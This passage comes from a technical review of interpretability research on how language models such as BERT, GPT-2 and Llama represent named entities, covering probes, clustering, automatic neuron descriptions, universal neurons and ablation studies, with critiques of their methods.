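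Dalvi and colleagues also used the clusters to search for neurons. They trained a linear classifier on the labelled clusters and used it to label words in 2 million new sentences, keeping only labels with a confidence above 97%. This gave about a million labelled words, including 2,748 occurrences of names the annotators had labelled as Muslim. They then ranked the dimensions of BERT's hidden states by their weights in a probe, as in the 2018 study of translation models. They needed only 19 dimensions to identify these names, compared with 74 for the general person tag.

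This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 2,748 occurrences come from only 106 different words, and a short list is easier to learn than the class of all persons. The counterexamples were chosen at random, so dimensions that respond to any personal name would already exclude most of them. The labels also came from a linear classifier on BERT's hidden states, so a linear probe on such states can almost certainly predict them.

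### ChatGPT as annotator

Labelling by hand had limited the work to 279 clusters in one layer. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) instead gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for a short label, which let them publish 39,000 labelled clusters from several models.

Human evaluators accepted 90.7% of the ChatGPT labels they checked, but rated about a quarter of the accepted ones as imprecise. ChatGPT was given only the words, so it labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data" until the researchers added example sentences. It also labelled 21 of 26 clusters that people had found meaningless. Mousi and colleagues attribute this to its ability to process large amounts of text. It may instead have produced labels because the prompt asked for one and didn't offer "none" as an answer.

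Some of the new labels combine named-entity classes. One, "Cities and universities in the southeastern United States", mixes places with organisations. Another combined football teams with stadiums, and a third combined people and places in the Middle East. The Swedish names in BERT's last layer may be a similar mixture, since the annotators gave them no class. The members of these groups have a region or subject in common more than a kind of entity. Such grouping would be useful for predicting words, because a report that mentions a stadium is likely to mention a team too.

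Mousi and colleagues trained probes for some of these categories. The probe for people and places in the Middle East reached 97% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 6 points, so it must have learned random labels with about 91% accuracy. The probe for tennis players' names did better, with 98% accuracy and a selectivity of 27 points, but memorisation could still explain some of that accuracy.

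They also used the labels to rank dimensions by difference in average activation, much as Gurnee and colleagues had ranked neurons. They discuss results for word classes in a BERT model trained further to tag parts of speech. The top ten dimensions for professions, for example, shared only one with the top ten for nouns in general. "Prices" and "Monetary Values" are clusters with nearly the same meaning, but "Prices" shared five of its top ten with numbers in general and "Monetary Values" shared only one. The ranking may be unstable, or the clusters may differ in a way their labels don't show. Ranking dimensions for Spanish male names or New York locations would be more relevant to entity categories, and the labels already exist.

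### Names that fit several categories

A name with several uses is hard to assign to a single cluster or a single class on a list. In metonymy, a name stands for something closely connected with what it usually names. "France" refers to a territory in "France borders Spain", to a government in "France signed the treaty" and to a football team in "France won 2–1".

Annotators who can label a country's name only as a location or an organisation must decide which applies at each mention. ACE's geo-political class removes much of this work because it covers both the France that borders Spain and the France that signs a treaty, although the class alone doesn't distinguish them. It doesn't cover France's football team.

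As with museums, the choice of scheme affects a neuron's score. A neuron that responds to countries only when they act as governments would have low recall for the geo-political class, even though it separates two uses that the class merges.

Current models also label such names differently from annotators. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write class labels into text, and it reached an F1 of 93.85% on CoNLL-2003. In 38.2% of its errors, the model got the name's boundaries right but its class wrong. For example, it labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, whereas CoNLL-2003 treats words derived from a place name as miscellaneous. Zhan and colleagues suggest that what the model learned in pre-training conflicts with the dataset's rules. If so, some of these errors reflect a different way of classifying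 names rather than a failure to recognise them. However, this evidence comes from the model's output, so it can't show which units are responsible for the distinction.

### Telling Georgia from Georgia

Context usually settles which entity an ambiguous name refers to. To measure whether hidden states reflect this, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested five models on 164,516 sentences with mentions of 7,877 known entities. They took the hidden state at the last token of each mention. The models read from left to right, so in "Harry Potter is a book title" they reach the name before the words that show what it refers to. The researchers therefore entered every sentence twice and used the second occurrence of the mention, when the model had already processed the whole sentence, though models rarely read text this way in practice.

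They first averaged the vectors of each entity's mentions to get its centre, and then assigned every mention to the nearest centre. Let $T_e$ be the mentions that truly refer to entity $e$, $C_e$ the mentions assigned to its centre, and $N$ the total number of mentions. The two scores are

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \max_{e'} |C_e \cap T_{e'}|, \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e |C_e \cap T_e|$$

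Purity measures how far each group consists of mentions of a single entity, and inverse purity measures how far each entity's mentions fall in a single group. F1 combines the two as it does precision and recall.

In an invented example where each vector is one number, four mentions of Georgia the US state are at 1, 1, 1 and −9, and six mentions of Georgia the country are at 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The centres are −1.5 and 2. Assigning each mention to the nearer centre puts three of the state's mentions in the country's group and two of the country's in the state's group. The country's group then has seven members, four of them correct. The state's group has three, of which one is correct and two refer to the country. Purity is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6, inverse purity is (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5, and F1 is about 0.55.

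Distances become misleading when the vectors are long. Sakata and colleagues therefore compressed them with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. They compared the models with FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and with random vectors:

| Dimensions | Llama-2 7B | FastText | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
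| 1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | – | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.93 | – | 0.99 |

In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors score higher than the model because each vector is part of the average that defines its own centre. With so many dimensions, that is enough to make this centre the nearest. The remaining tests use 20 dimensions, where random vectors score close to zero. FastText still does well there, because most names in the data refer to only one entity and the name alone identifies it.

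The harder test uses only ambiguous names. The researchers measured a name's ambiguity by its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of its mentions that refer to entity $i$. "Ohio" refers to the state in 198 mentions and the river in 12, so its entropy is about 0.22 (with natural logarithms). "Oxford" is split between the English city, the university, a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency, and its entropy is about 1.2. The researchers also tested the opposite problem, in which one entity has several names, and measured how much the spellings differ. The score in both tests is the area under a curve of F1 against difficulty.

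| Llama-2 7B layer | Ambiguous names | Varying names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.817 | 0.695 |
| 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| 16 | 0.844 | 0.761 |
| 32 | 0.877 | 0.635 |

FastText scored 0.352 on ambiguous names, so the model must be using context to separate them. But random vectors scored 0.666, probably because each name has only a few candidate entities, so the model's advantage is smaller than the gap to FastText suggests.

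In the later layers, the model still separates entities that share a name, but it groups the different names of one entity less well. Sakata and colleagues suggest that these layers increasingly serve to predict the next word. Names with little in common are hard to group even in the best layer. For the basketball club Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, F1 was only 0.5.

Individual entities are most distinct around layers 6 to 8 in this model, whereas the study of Few-NERD types found the best separation about halfway through Llama 3.1 8B. The identity study selected the directions that separate entities, but the study of types compared vectors without any such selection, so the difference in layers doesn't show that the model identifies the individual before the type.

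The vectors also retain information about the kind of entity. Tesla's nearest neighbour, for example, is Nissan, another car maker. To test whether the model can use these vectors, the researchers copied a mention's hidden state into a question that asked whether X was the correct entity or its nearest neighbour. With states from early layers, Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. It did slightly better on entities whose mentions were better separated, but the correlation was only 0.18.

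### Detecting mentions without a type

A model may also represent that a stretch of text is a mention without representing its class or which entity it refers to. *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a 274,000-parameter probe to detect mentions from layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B. The training labels gave the start and end of each mention, but not its class.

The probe computes a matching score for each pair of tokens, which is meant to be high when both belong to the same mention. For a candidate such as "New York Film Festival", it combines three matching scores with two values, one for the last token and one for the token after it. The score for "New" and "Festival" helps determine whether they belong together, and the value for the token after "Festival" helps determine whether the mention has ended.

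Across 13 datasets, the probe found 92.6% of the labelled mentions without further training, including 94.8% in CoNLL-2003. Recall fell to 42% on ACE 2005, partly because ACE labels pronouns and the training data did not. ACE also labels "the president" as a mention, while the probe had learned to mark only "president".

The probe's precision was only 23.2% when measured against the datasets' own labels. Many of the extra mentions it found were entities that the datasets don't label, such as names inside longer names. Morand and colleagues therefore had a language model judge about 10,000 of the probe's predictions using Wikipedia's definition of an entity, and checked 1,800 of these judgements by hand. After correcting for the judge's leniency, they estimated precision at about 89%. The definition is broad enough that they count even "philosopher" and "oxidation process" as mentions. People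 and the judge also agreed only moderately after accounting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.36).

The probe worked almost as well on the output of the first layer as on later ones. A word's hidden state there still depends heavily on the word itself, so capital letters and parts of speech could account for much of the result. Probes on different models usually marked similar mentions, with an overlap score above 75% for most of the left-to-right models. Morand and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a notion of what a mention is. But all the probes learned from the same annotations, which would make them agree somewhat anyway.

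### From clusters to neurons

City names can form a cluster under many different arrangements of neurons. Their internal states could be close together at layer 8 because one neuron in an earlier layer adds the same vector to all of them, because separate neurons for American and European cities add similar vectors, or because their word vectors were similar from the start.

Clusters don't show which dimensions of the hidden state encode a category, because clustering depends only on the distances between vectors, and rotating all the vectors leaves those distances unchanged. Suppose the vectors for cities are at (5, 0) and all others are at (0, 0). The first dimension then identifies cities perfectly, and the second carries no information about them. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees moves cities to about (3.5, 3.5), so both dimensions now identify them, but the clusters stay the same.

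Clusters are more useful as a source of labels. For example, a researcher could record MLP neuron activations on mentions of Californian cities, a category that no standard scheme has, and train a one-neuron probe to detect it. The researcher could then measure the probe's precision on near misses from neighbouring clusters in the tree, such as cities in Nevada.

If no cluster matches a category, that is only weak evidence that no neuron encodes it. The algorithm puts each mention in exactly one cluster, so surnames that it has grouped by country can't also form a group of tennis players. A neuron for tennis players could still exist, with the mentions that activate it most strongly spread over a dozen clusters.

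## Describing neurons from the text that activates them

Researchers can also describe a neuron without using labels or clusters. They collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a language model writes a phrase describing what the passages have in common. The phrase can describe a category that no annotation scheme contains, or a single town. Unlike a cluster of hidden states, the phrase applies to one neuron. But a language model can write a plausible phrase for almost any set of passages, so researchers also need a way to check how well the phrase fits the neuron.

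### Writing and scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. They first ran text through the model under study and kept the excerpts on which the neuron was most active. A second model, the explainer, received these excerpts with their activations and wrote a short description. A third, the simulator, then received the description and some excerpts without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

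$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Suppose that a neuron responds only to cities in Nevada, and the explainer describes it as "names of cities". The numbers here are invented.

| Token | True activation | Predicted from "names of cities" |
|---|---|---|
| Vegas | 10 | 9 |
| Reno | 8 | 9 |
| singer | 0 | 0 |
| drove | 0 | 0 |
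| her | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.99, although the description is far too broad. If the test text also contained "Paris" and "Baghdad", each with a true activation of 0 and a prediction of 9, the correlation would fall to 0.57.

Test text seldom contains the near misses that would show a description to be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that the original score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. It gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the wrong half of the description will almost never lower the score.

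### From GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The descriptions scored only 0.151 on average. About 1,700 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the work that most of the neurons they describe are not very interesting. OpenAI also noted that a neuron may represent a single concept for which people have no word, in which case no short description would fit.

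Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research laboratory Transluce, applied the method to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. The model's neurons are gated and can have negative activations, so they described each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative activations separately. The explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each, and they kept the one that scored highest on 20 strongly activating excerpts and 5 random ones. The process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

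For 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. However, they had trained the simulator on similar automatic descriptions, which may have favoured that style. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Much of the apparent improvement over GPT-2 XL may therefore come from the simulator. The two projects also studied different models with different text.

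### What high-scoring descriptions get wrong

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit the description (recall).

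The second figure may be too harsh, because the test counts any activation above zero, however weak. But the original scores did not indicate which of these 300 descriptions were better, since their correlation with F1 in the audit was −0.1.

Some of the errors concern names and dates:

| Description (shortened) | Fits and activates the neuron | Fits but does not activate it | Text that activates it without fitting |
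|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | a sentence about Philadelphia |
| four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | a sentence about revamping a website |
| names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a sentence about a software engineer |
| technology words, especially Linux and robots | Raspberry Pi | Ubuntu | a sentence about a restraining order |

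The neuron in the first row would count as a category neuron for days of the week if judged by its description alone, but it misses at least one day. Huang and colleagues also copied neurons' activations between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" to see whether the answers changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons as their descriptions implied.

### Brands, towns and a coast

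*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) gives descriptions of five neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, including two that mainly concern entities. Transluce's method describes the first, in layer 5, as responding to brand names, trademarks and unique identifiers. Its examples are "RealEstate", "NewYork", "americanstandard" and "homedepot". Two of these are brands, but "New York" is a place and "real estate" isn't a name. All four are two words written as one, as in web addresses. The neuron may therefore respond to this way of writing, which happens to be common among brands.

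For the second neuron, also in layer 5, Transluce's method lists eight American cities, all university towns, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla and Orono. The standard schemes would label them as places, the same label they would give Las Vegas. According to the description, a university or a state often precedes the city's name, so part of the response could come from that context. A fair test would use the same names without that context, and towns of similar size without a university.

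A neuron that Choi and colleagues call "West/East coast" crosses the standard entity classes. Its strongest negative activations come from text about the Pacific Northwest, including Portland, Puget Sound and houses for sale in Kent, Washington. Its strongest positive activations come from text that includes "east coast" beers such as Dogfish Head, and a timestamp ending in "-0500", the offset for US Eastern Standard Time. A named-entity scheme could label Portland as a location, Dogfish Head as an organisation and the timestamp as a time. The positive examples also include ski routes in the eastern Sierra, which is in California, so the neuron may respond more to "east" as a direction than to the East Coast. A researcher who saw only the positive examples would have missed the Pacific Northwest.

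### How many neurons concern entities

These examples don't show how common entity neurons are, since the researchers chose them as illustrations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, come closer to an inventory, though only of neurons that recur across separately trained copies of a model. They compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens.

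With 98,304 candidates, the best match can be fairly good by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted the best correlation they could get from random mixtures of neurons. If $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ the correlation with a mixture, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

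A neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.85, against 0.25 for the mixtures, has an excess correlation of 0.60. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and only 1,253 neurons met this threshold. In a related experiment, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training, and over 80% of the universal neurons remained universal at later stages.

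To sort these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues tried several hundred labels, such as "contains a digit", and computed how much of the variance in a neuron's activation each label accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\text{activation without the label}) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\text{activation with the label})}{\sigma^2(\text{all activations})}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label. For neuron A in the earlier table of ten mentions, the label "city" accounts for 43% of the variance. Broadening the label to "place", which adds Nevada and Iraq, raises this to 98%, so the broader category would correctly score higher.

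The most common universal neurons respond to one particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet (18 of the 26 have at least one), to the previous token, to the position in the text or to a grammatical property such as the plural. A final family responds to topics, concepts and contexts, such as medical text, and includes three neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Like BERT's cluster of Californian places, these three are narrower than any location class.

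Entities thus make up a small part of the neuron families the study describes, but its labels would have missed many entity neurons. Labels for spelling and grammar are easy to generate automatically. For meaning, the researchers had only the source of each text and some topics they had labelled by hand, and they say this left many interpretable neurons uncategorised. They did not test the standard named-entity classes, and some of the neurons for single words may also respond to names. They also did not sort the other 97,000 or so neurons, which had no close counterpart in the other models.

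### One neuron with two descriptions

Neuronpedia, a public website that describes neurons and features from many models, has two descriptions of neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 described it as mentions of a specific NBA player, including stat lines and play descriptions, and repeated numerals and patterns like ASCII art. Both models used the same type of prompt, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, which adapts the one by Bills and colleagues. Neither description has a score.

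The two descriptions could come from the same excerpts. If most of the excerpts were basketball reports, they would contain the names of the player, teammates and the teams' cities. One explainer might generalise from these names to people and places, while another might describe only the player who recurs. The excerpts would support both descriptions because they would contain no names from outside basketball.

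The explainers' descriptions may also have differed in how many of the excerpts they covered. If a few excerpts consisted of repeated numerals, GPT-4 Turbo could have left them out as noise. The neuron would then be polysemantic, and its first description would cover only part of what it does.

It is also possible that neither description is right. In layer 0 the model has applied attention only once, so the neuron has little context from which to identify a player. Stat lines are full of digits, as are strings of repeated numerals. The neuron might therefore respond to certain digits or fragments of names rather than to the player. This is a guess, but a few test inputs would help to separate the readings:

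| Input | Names or locations | One player and repeated numerals | Certain digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the player's name | active | active | inactive |
| another player's name | active | inactive | inactive |
| Las Vegas | active | inactive | inactive |
| a long row of one digit | inactive | active | active for some digits |
| "2005" | inactive | inactive | active for some digits |

The choice of description affects any count of entity neurons. This neuron would cover two standard classes under GPT-4 Turbo's description, but would be closer to an entity cell that also responds to text without entities under GPT-5's. If it is a digit neuron, it would not belong in the count.

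### Splitting a description into several

Liu and colleagues designed NeuronScope for neurons that a single phrase cannot describe. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with nearly the same meaning, and the system keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each description up to five times, with eight candidates per round, and keeps those whose predicted activations correlate best with the actual ones.

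They tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives the range across the four layers.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting improved the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. But both conditions used the same splitting, so these figures don't show that several descriptions are better than one. The researchers also chose the neurons that were active most often, which may have more meanings than most neurons.

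A neuron can have several descriptions without having several unrelated meanings. NeuronScope produced three for the neuron that responds to university towns: the token "Rolla", towns linked to a notable institution, and any town in the world. Rolla fits all three. The descriptions are guesses at how general the neuron is, and at most one can be right about where its category ends. Similarly, the neuron for run-together names got separate descriptions for web addresses, compound brand names and programming terms written without spaces, which could all reflect one response to spelling.

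Optimising for correlation can also make a description too specific. One description of a layer 10 neuron mentions "combo" as a pairing of "rabadon and void staff", two items from the video game *League of Legends*. This is probably because a few of the test excerpts came from discussions of the game, though the neuron may distinguish this pairing from others.

### How much text a description needs

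Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score can mislead when the sample is small. They worked with vision models, but the mathematics applies to any unit with an activation. Suppose a researcher scores every concept on a list by accuracy, the share of examples on which the neuron and the concept agree (both present or both absent). With $n$ random examples and $|C|$ concepts, every score is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within this distance of its true value:

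$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the distance is 0.023.

Accuracy, however, is not very informative for rare concepts. In one of their simulations, a neuron is active in 5% of examples and the concept occurs in 0.1%. The link is strong, since the neuron is active in 90% of the examples with the concept. Yet the accuracy is 0.9508, barely above the 0.95 that a concept that never occurred would get. The share of the concept's examples that activate the neuron would be more informative, but only about 10 of the 10,000 examples contain the concept. With a sample of 10, the distance grows to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

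This is a serious problem for entities, because most are rare. The name Rolla probably occurs in far fewer than one in a thousand passages, so testing a description that mentions it would take an enormous random sample. It is more practical to choose passages that contain the name, as Huang and colleagues did with phrases that fit a description.

Yan and colleagues also measure stability. They draw many new samples from the same data, repeat the search on each, and return a set of concepts that contains the best match with a chosen probability. For neuron 0 in GPT-2 small, such a set might contain both personal names and the basketball player, which would at least show the uncertainty. The guarantee requires a fixed list of concepts and randomly chosen examples. Transluce's method meets neither condition because its explainer can write any phrase and most of the excerpts are those with the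 strongest activations.

### Descriptions based on a neuron's output

A description of the input covers only what a neuron detects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes what it contributes to the prediction. In one example, a unit is active on text about business and competition but makes words related to war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

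VocabProj ranks the vocabulary by a neuron's writing vector, much as Geva and colleagues did, and GPT-4o mini describes the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. TokenChange holds the neuron at a high activation while the model reads 32 random texts, and GPT-4o mini describes the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods take much less compute than searching a large corpus for strong activations.

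The researchers tested the descriptions on 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers strengthened the neuron while the model wrote text, and did the same with two other neurons. A judge then had to pick the text that matched the description.

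Descriptions based on the strongest excerpts passed the input test for 85.6% of neurons, and Transluce's passed for 89.8%. The two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, reached 71.2% and 74%. The input test is easy, because the description "names of cities" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Las Vegas. In the output test, the output-based methods did better. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall, although Transluce's descriptions remained slightly ahead on inputs. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* has likewise included output evidence since May 2025, by showing the explainer the tokens that a unit makes more likely.

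An inventory of entity neurons based on their outputs would include different neurons from one based on the text that activates them. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 medium that make the integers from 1700 to 2050 more likely as the next token, and others that make years less likely. The latter are more active just before a year than elsewhere, perhaps because they respond when a year is plausible but not certain. A search for neurons active at dates could miss them, because their strongest activations may fall on the words before the date.

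## Switching single entity neurons off and on

Probes, clusters and descriptions show what a neuron responds to, but not whether the model relies on it. To test that, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model runs and see how the model's answers change. Most of this work uses facts about named entities, because researchers can measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

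### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and looked for the neurons with the most influence on the probability of "Dublin". If $\bar{w}_i$ is neuron $i$'s normal activation, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when that neuron has activation $w$, the neuron's score is

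$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar{w}_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the change in $P$ as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. Because only one neuron changes, the total is $P(\bar{w}_i)-P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were inactive. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact. This left about four per fact, mostly in the top layers.

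Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The first result is partly due to the score used to select the neurons, which favours those with this effect. A better test measured the neurons' mean activation on new text from the web, with the answer masked. It was 0.485 on text that contained both entities in a fact, and 0.019 on text that contained only the first.

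These neurons respond to facts more than to entities. The two neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland averaged 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to the Irish capital, but only 1.27 on a sentence that named the same city and country but called Dublin an iconic destination. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, so some of the neurons probably track the relation.

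Later studies question whether such neurons store facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They traced "this" and "that" to one neuron in BERT, and "these" and "those" to another. Suppressing knowledge neurons shifted word probabilities but had little effect on which word the model ranked first. They conclude that MLP layers hold patterns of token use, which they don't count as knowledge.

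Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the search in the last layer of GPT-2 small. He found many of the same neurons for nearly every fact, which should not happen if each neuron stored a particular fact. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that the probability rose because these neurons normally push the prediction towards common words like "the". He tested 20 prompts and one layer of a small model, and leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

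Neuron 2600, one of the recurring neurons, is more active on currencies, dates and names than on abstract adjectives. That range is close to the full set of MUC-6 classes. But Balogh selected it from neurons that are active on more than 75% of all tokens, so it can't be specific to entities.

### Neurons for a question

Dai and colleagues' method needs an answer that is a single word. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, avoided this limit by turning questions into multiple choice, so that Llama-2-7B had to produce only a letter. They computed a score like Dai and colleagues' for each neuron and then reduced it for neurons that scored highly on many questions. If $|C|$ is the number of questions and $n_i$ the number on which neuron $i$ scores highly, they multiplied its score by

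$$\log\frac{|C|}{n_i+1}$$

With 100 questions, a neuron that comes up once gets a factor of 3.9, and one that comes up 49 times gets 0.7. Chen and colleagues also removed neurons that came up in more than 30% of cases. This left about 13 neurons per question for school subjects and about 15 for factual questions in six languages.

For the factual questions, doubling these neurons' activations changed the probability of the correct answer 41 times as much as it did for unrelated questions. For school subjects, the ratio was only 4.4. Different subjects also shared 35% to 49% of their neurons, whereas different languages shared 2% to 13%. The results are therefore better evidence that neurons are sensitive to language than that they are sensitive to biology or geography. The results are weak evidence about kinds of entity, because Chen and colleagues did not group the questions by what they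 were about.

Chen and colleagues wanted neurons specific to individual questions, so they discarded others, including one that makes "July", "June", "March", "April" and "November" more likely as the next word. A study of entity categories would have kept it as a possible month neuron.

### Looking for one entity's neuron

In their knowledge-neuron study, Dai and colleagues varied the wording of prompts about a single fact. Yona and colleagues instead used prompts about different attributes of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". A neuron that responds equally to both is less likely to depend on a particular fact.

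They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons have much larger activations than others, so they rescaled each one using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 generic prompts:

$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A value of 10 means that the activation is ten standard deviations above the neuron's average. The stability score then combines the rescaled activations from all prompts about the entity (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

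$$S = \frac{\text{mean}(z)^2}{\text{std}(z)}$$

In this invented example, two neurons each respond to two prompts about the same person:

| Neuron | z on the first prompt | z on the second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| variable | 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

The steady neuron scores much higher than the variable one, even though its mean is lower. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron with steadily negative activations can also have the highest score.

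Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using only two prompts per entity can make the results unstable. The standard deviation is then half the difference between the two values, so nearly equal values produce a huge score. A neuron with the modest values 3.00 and 3.02 would score 906, higher than both neurons in the table. Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, has about 530,000 neurons, so some will have nearly equal values by chance. More prompts would make this much rarer.

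A neuron that responds to every name could also score highly, because generic prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" end in an ordinary word. But the 200 entities in the study have 197 different top neurons, so few of these neurons can respond to all names alike.

### Early layers

In Qwen2.5-7B, 198 of the 200 top neurons are in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. Yona and colleagues regard this as an empirical result because they ranked neurons from all layers together. But the score may favour early layers. The two prompts differ in one word, and in the early layers little information from that word has reached the name's last token, so activations on that token will tend to be steady across the two prompts whether or not the neuron has anything to do with the entity.

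This can't be the full explanation, because the same score picks out neurons across a wider range of generally deeper layers in four models from other families. Something about Qwen2.5-7B must add to the effect.

The two exceptions are the neurons for "Power", in layer 22, and "Saw", in layer 27. Neither passed the ablation test described next, nor did any of the 16 candidates in layer 0. All the neurons that passed are in layers 1 to 5.

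### Negative ablation

To test whether a candidate neuron affects recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor $\alpha$ while the model answered questions about the entity. They lowered $\alpha$ from 1, which leaves the activation unchanged, to −3 and measured how much of the model's recall remained, using questions about unfamiliar names as a baseline. For the Obama neuron, the recall score fell from 1.0 to 0.123 at $\alpha=-3$, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996.

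A negative factor reverses a neuron's contribution, which can also cancel similar contributions from other neurons. In the earlier made-up example, a neuron for Las Vegas added (0, 2, 4) to the hidden state. With $\alpha=0$ it would add nothing, and with $\alpha=-3$ it would add (0, −6, −12). If a second neuron also adds (0, 2, 4), the model keeps that contribution when the first neuron is switched off. With $\alpha=-3$, the two neurons together add (0, −4, −8), so the first more than cancels the second.

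The ablation by Yona and colleagues is better evidence that the neuron writes in a direction that matters for the entity than that the neuron is necessary for recall. They describe it as a test of necessity, but showing necessity would require the loss of recall to appear at $\alpha=0$, the setting at which Gurnee and colleagues' neurons for personal attributes made very little difference.

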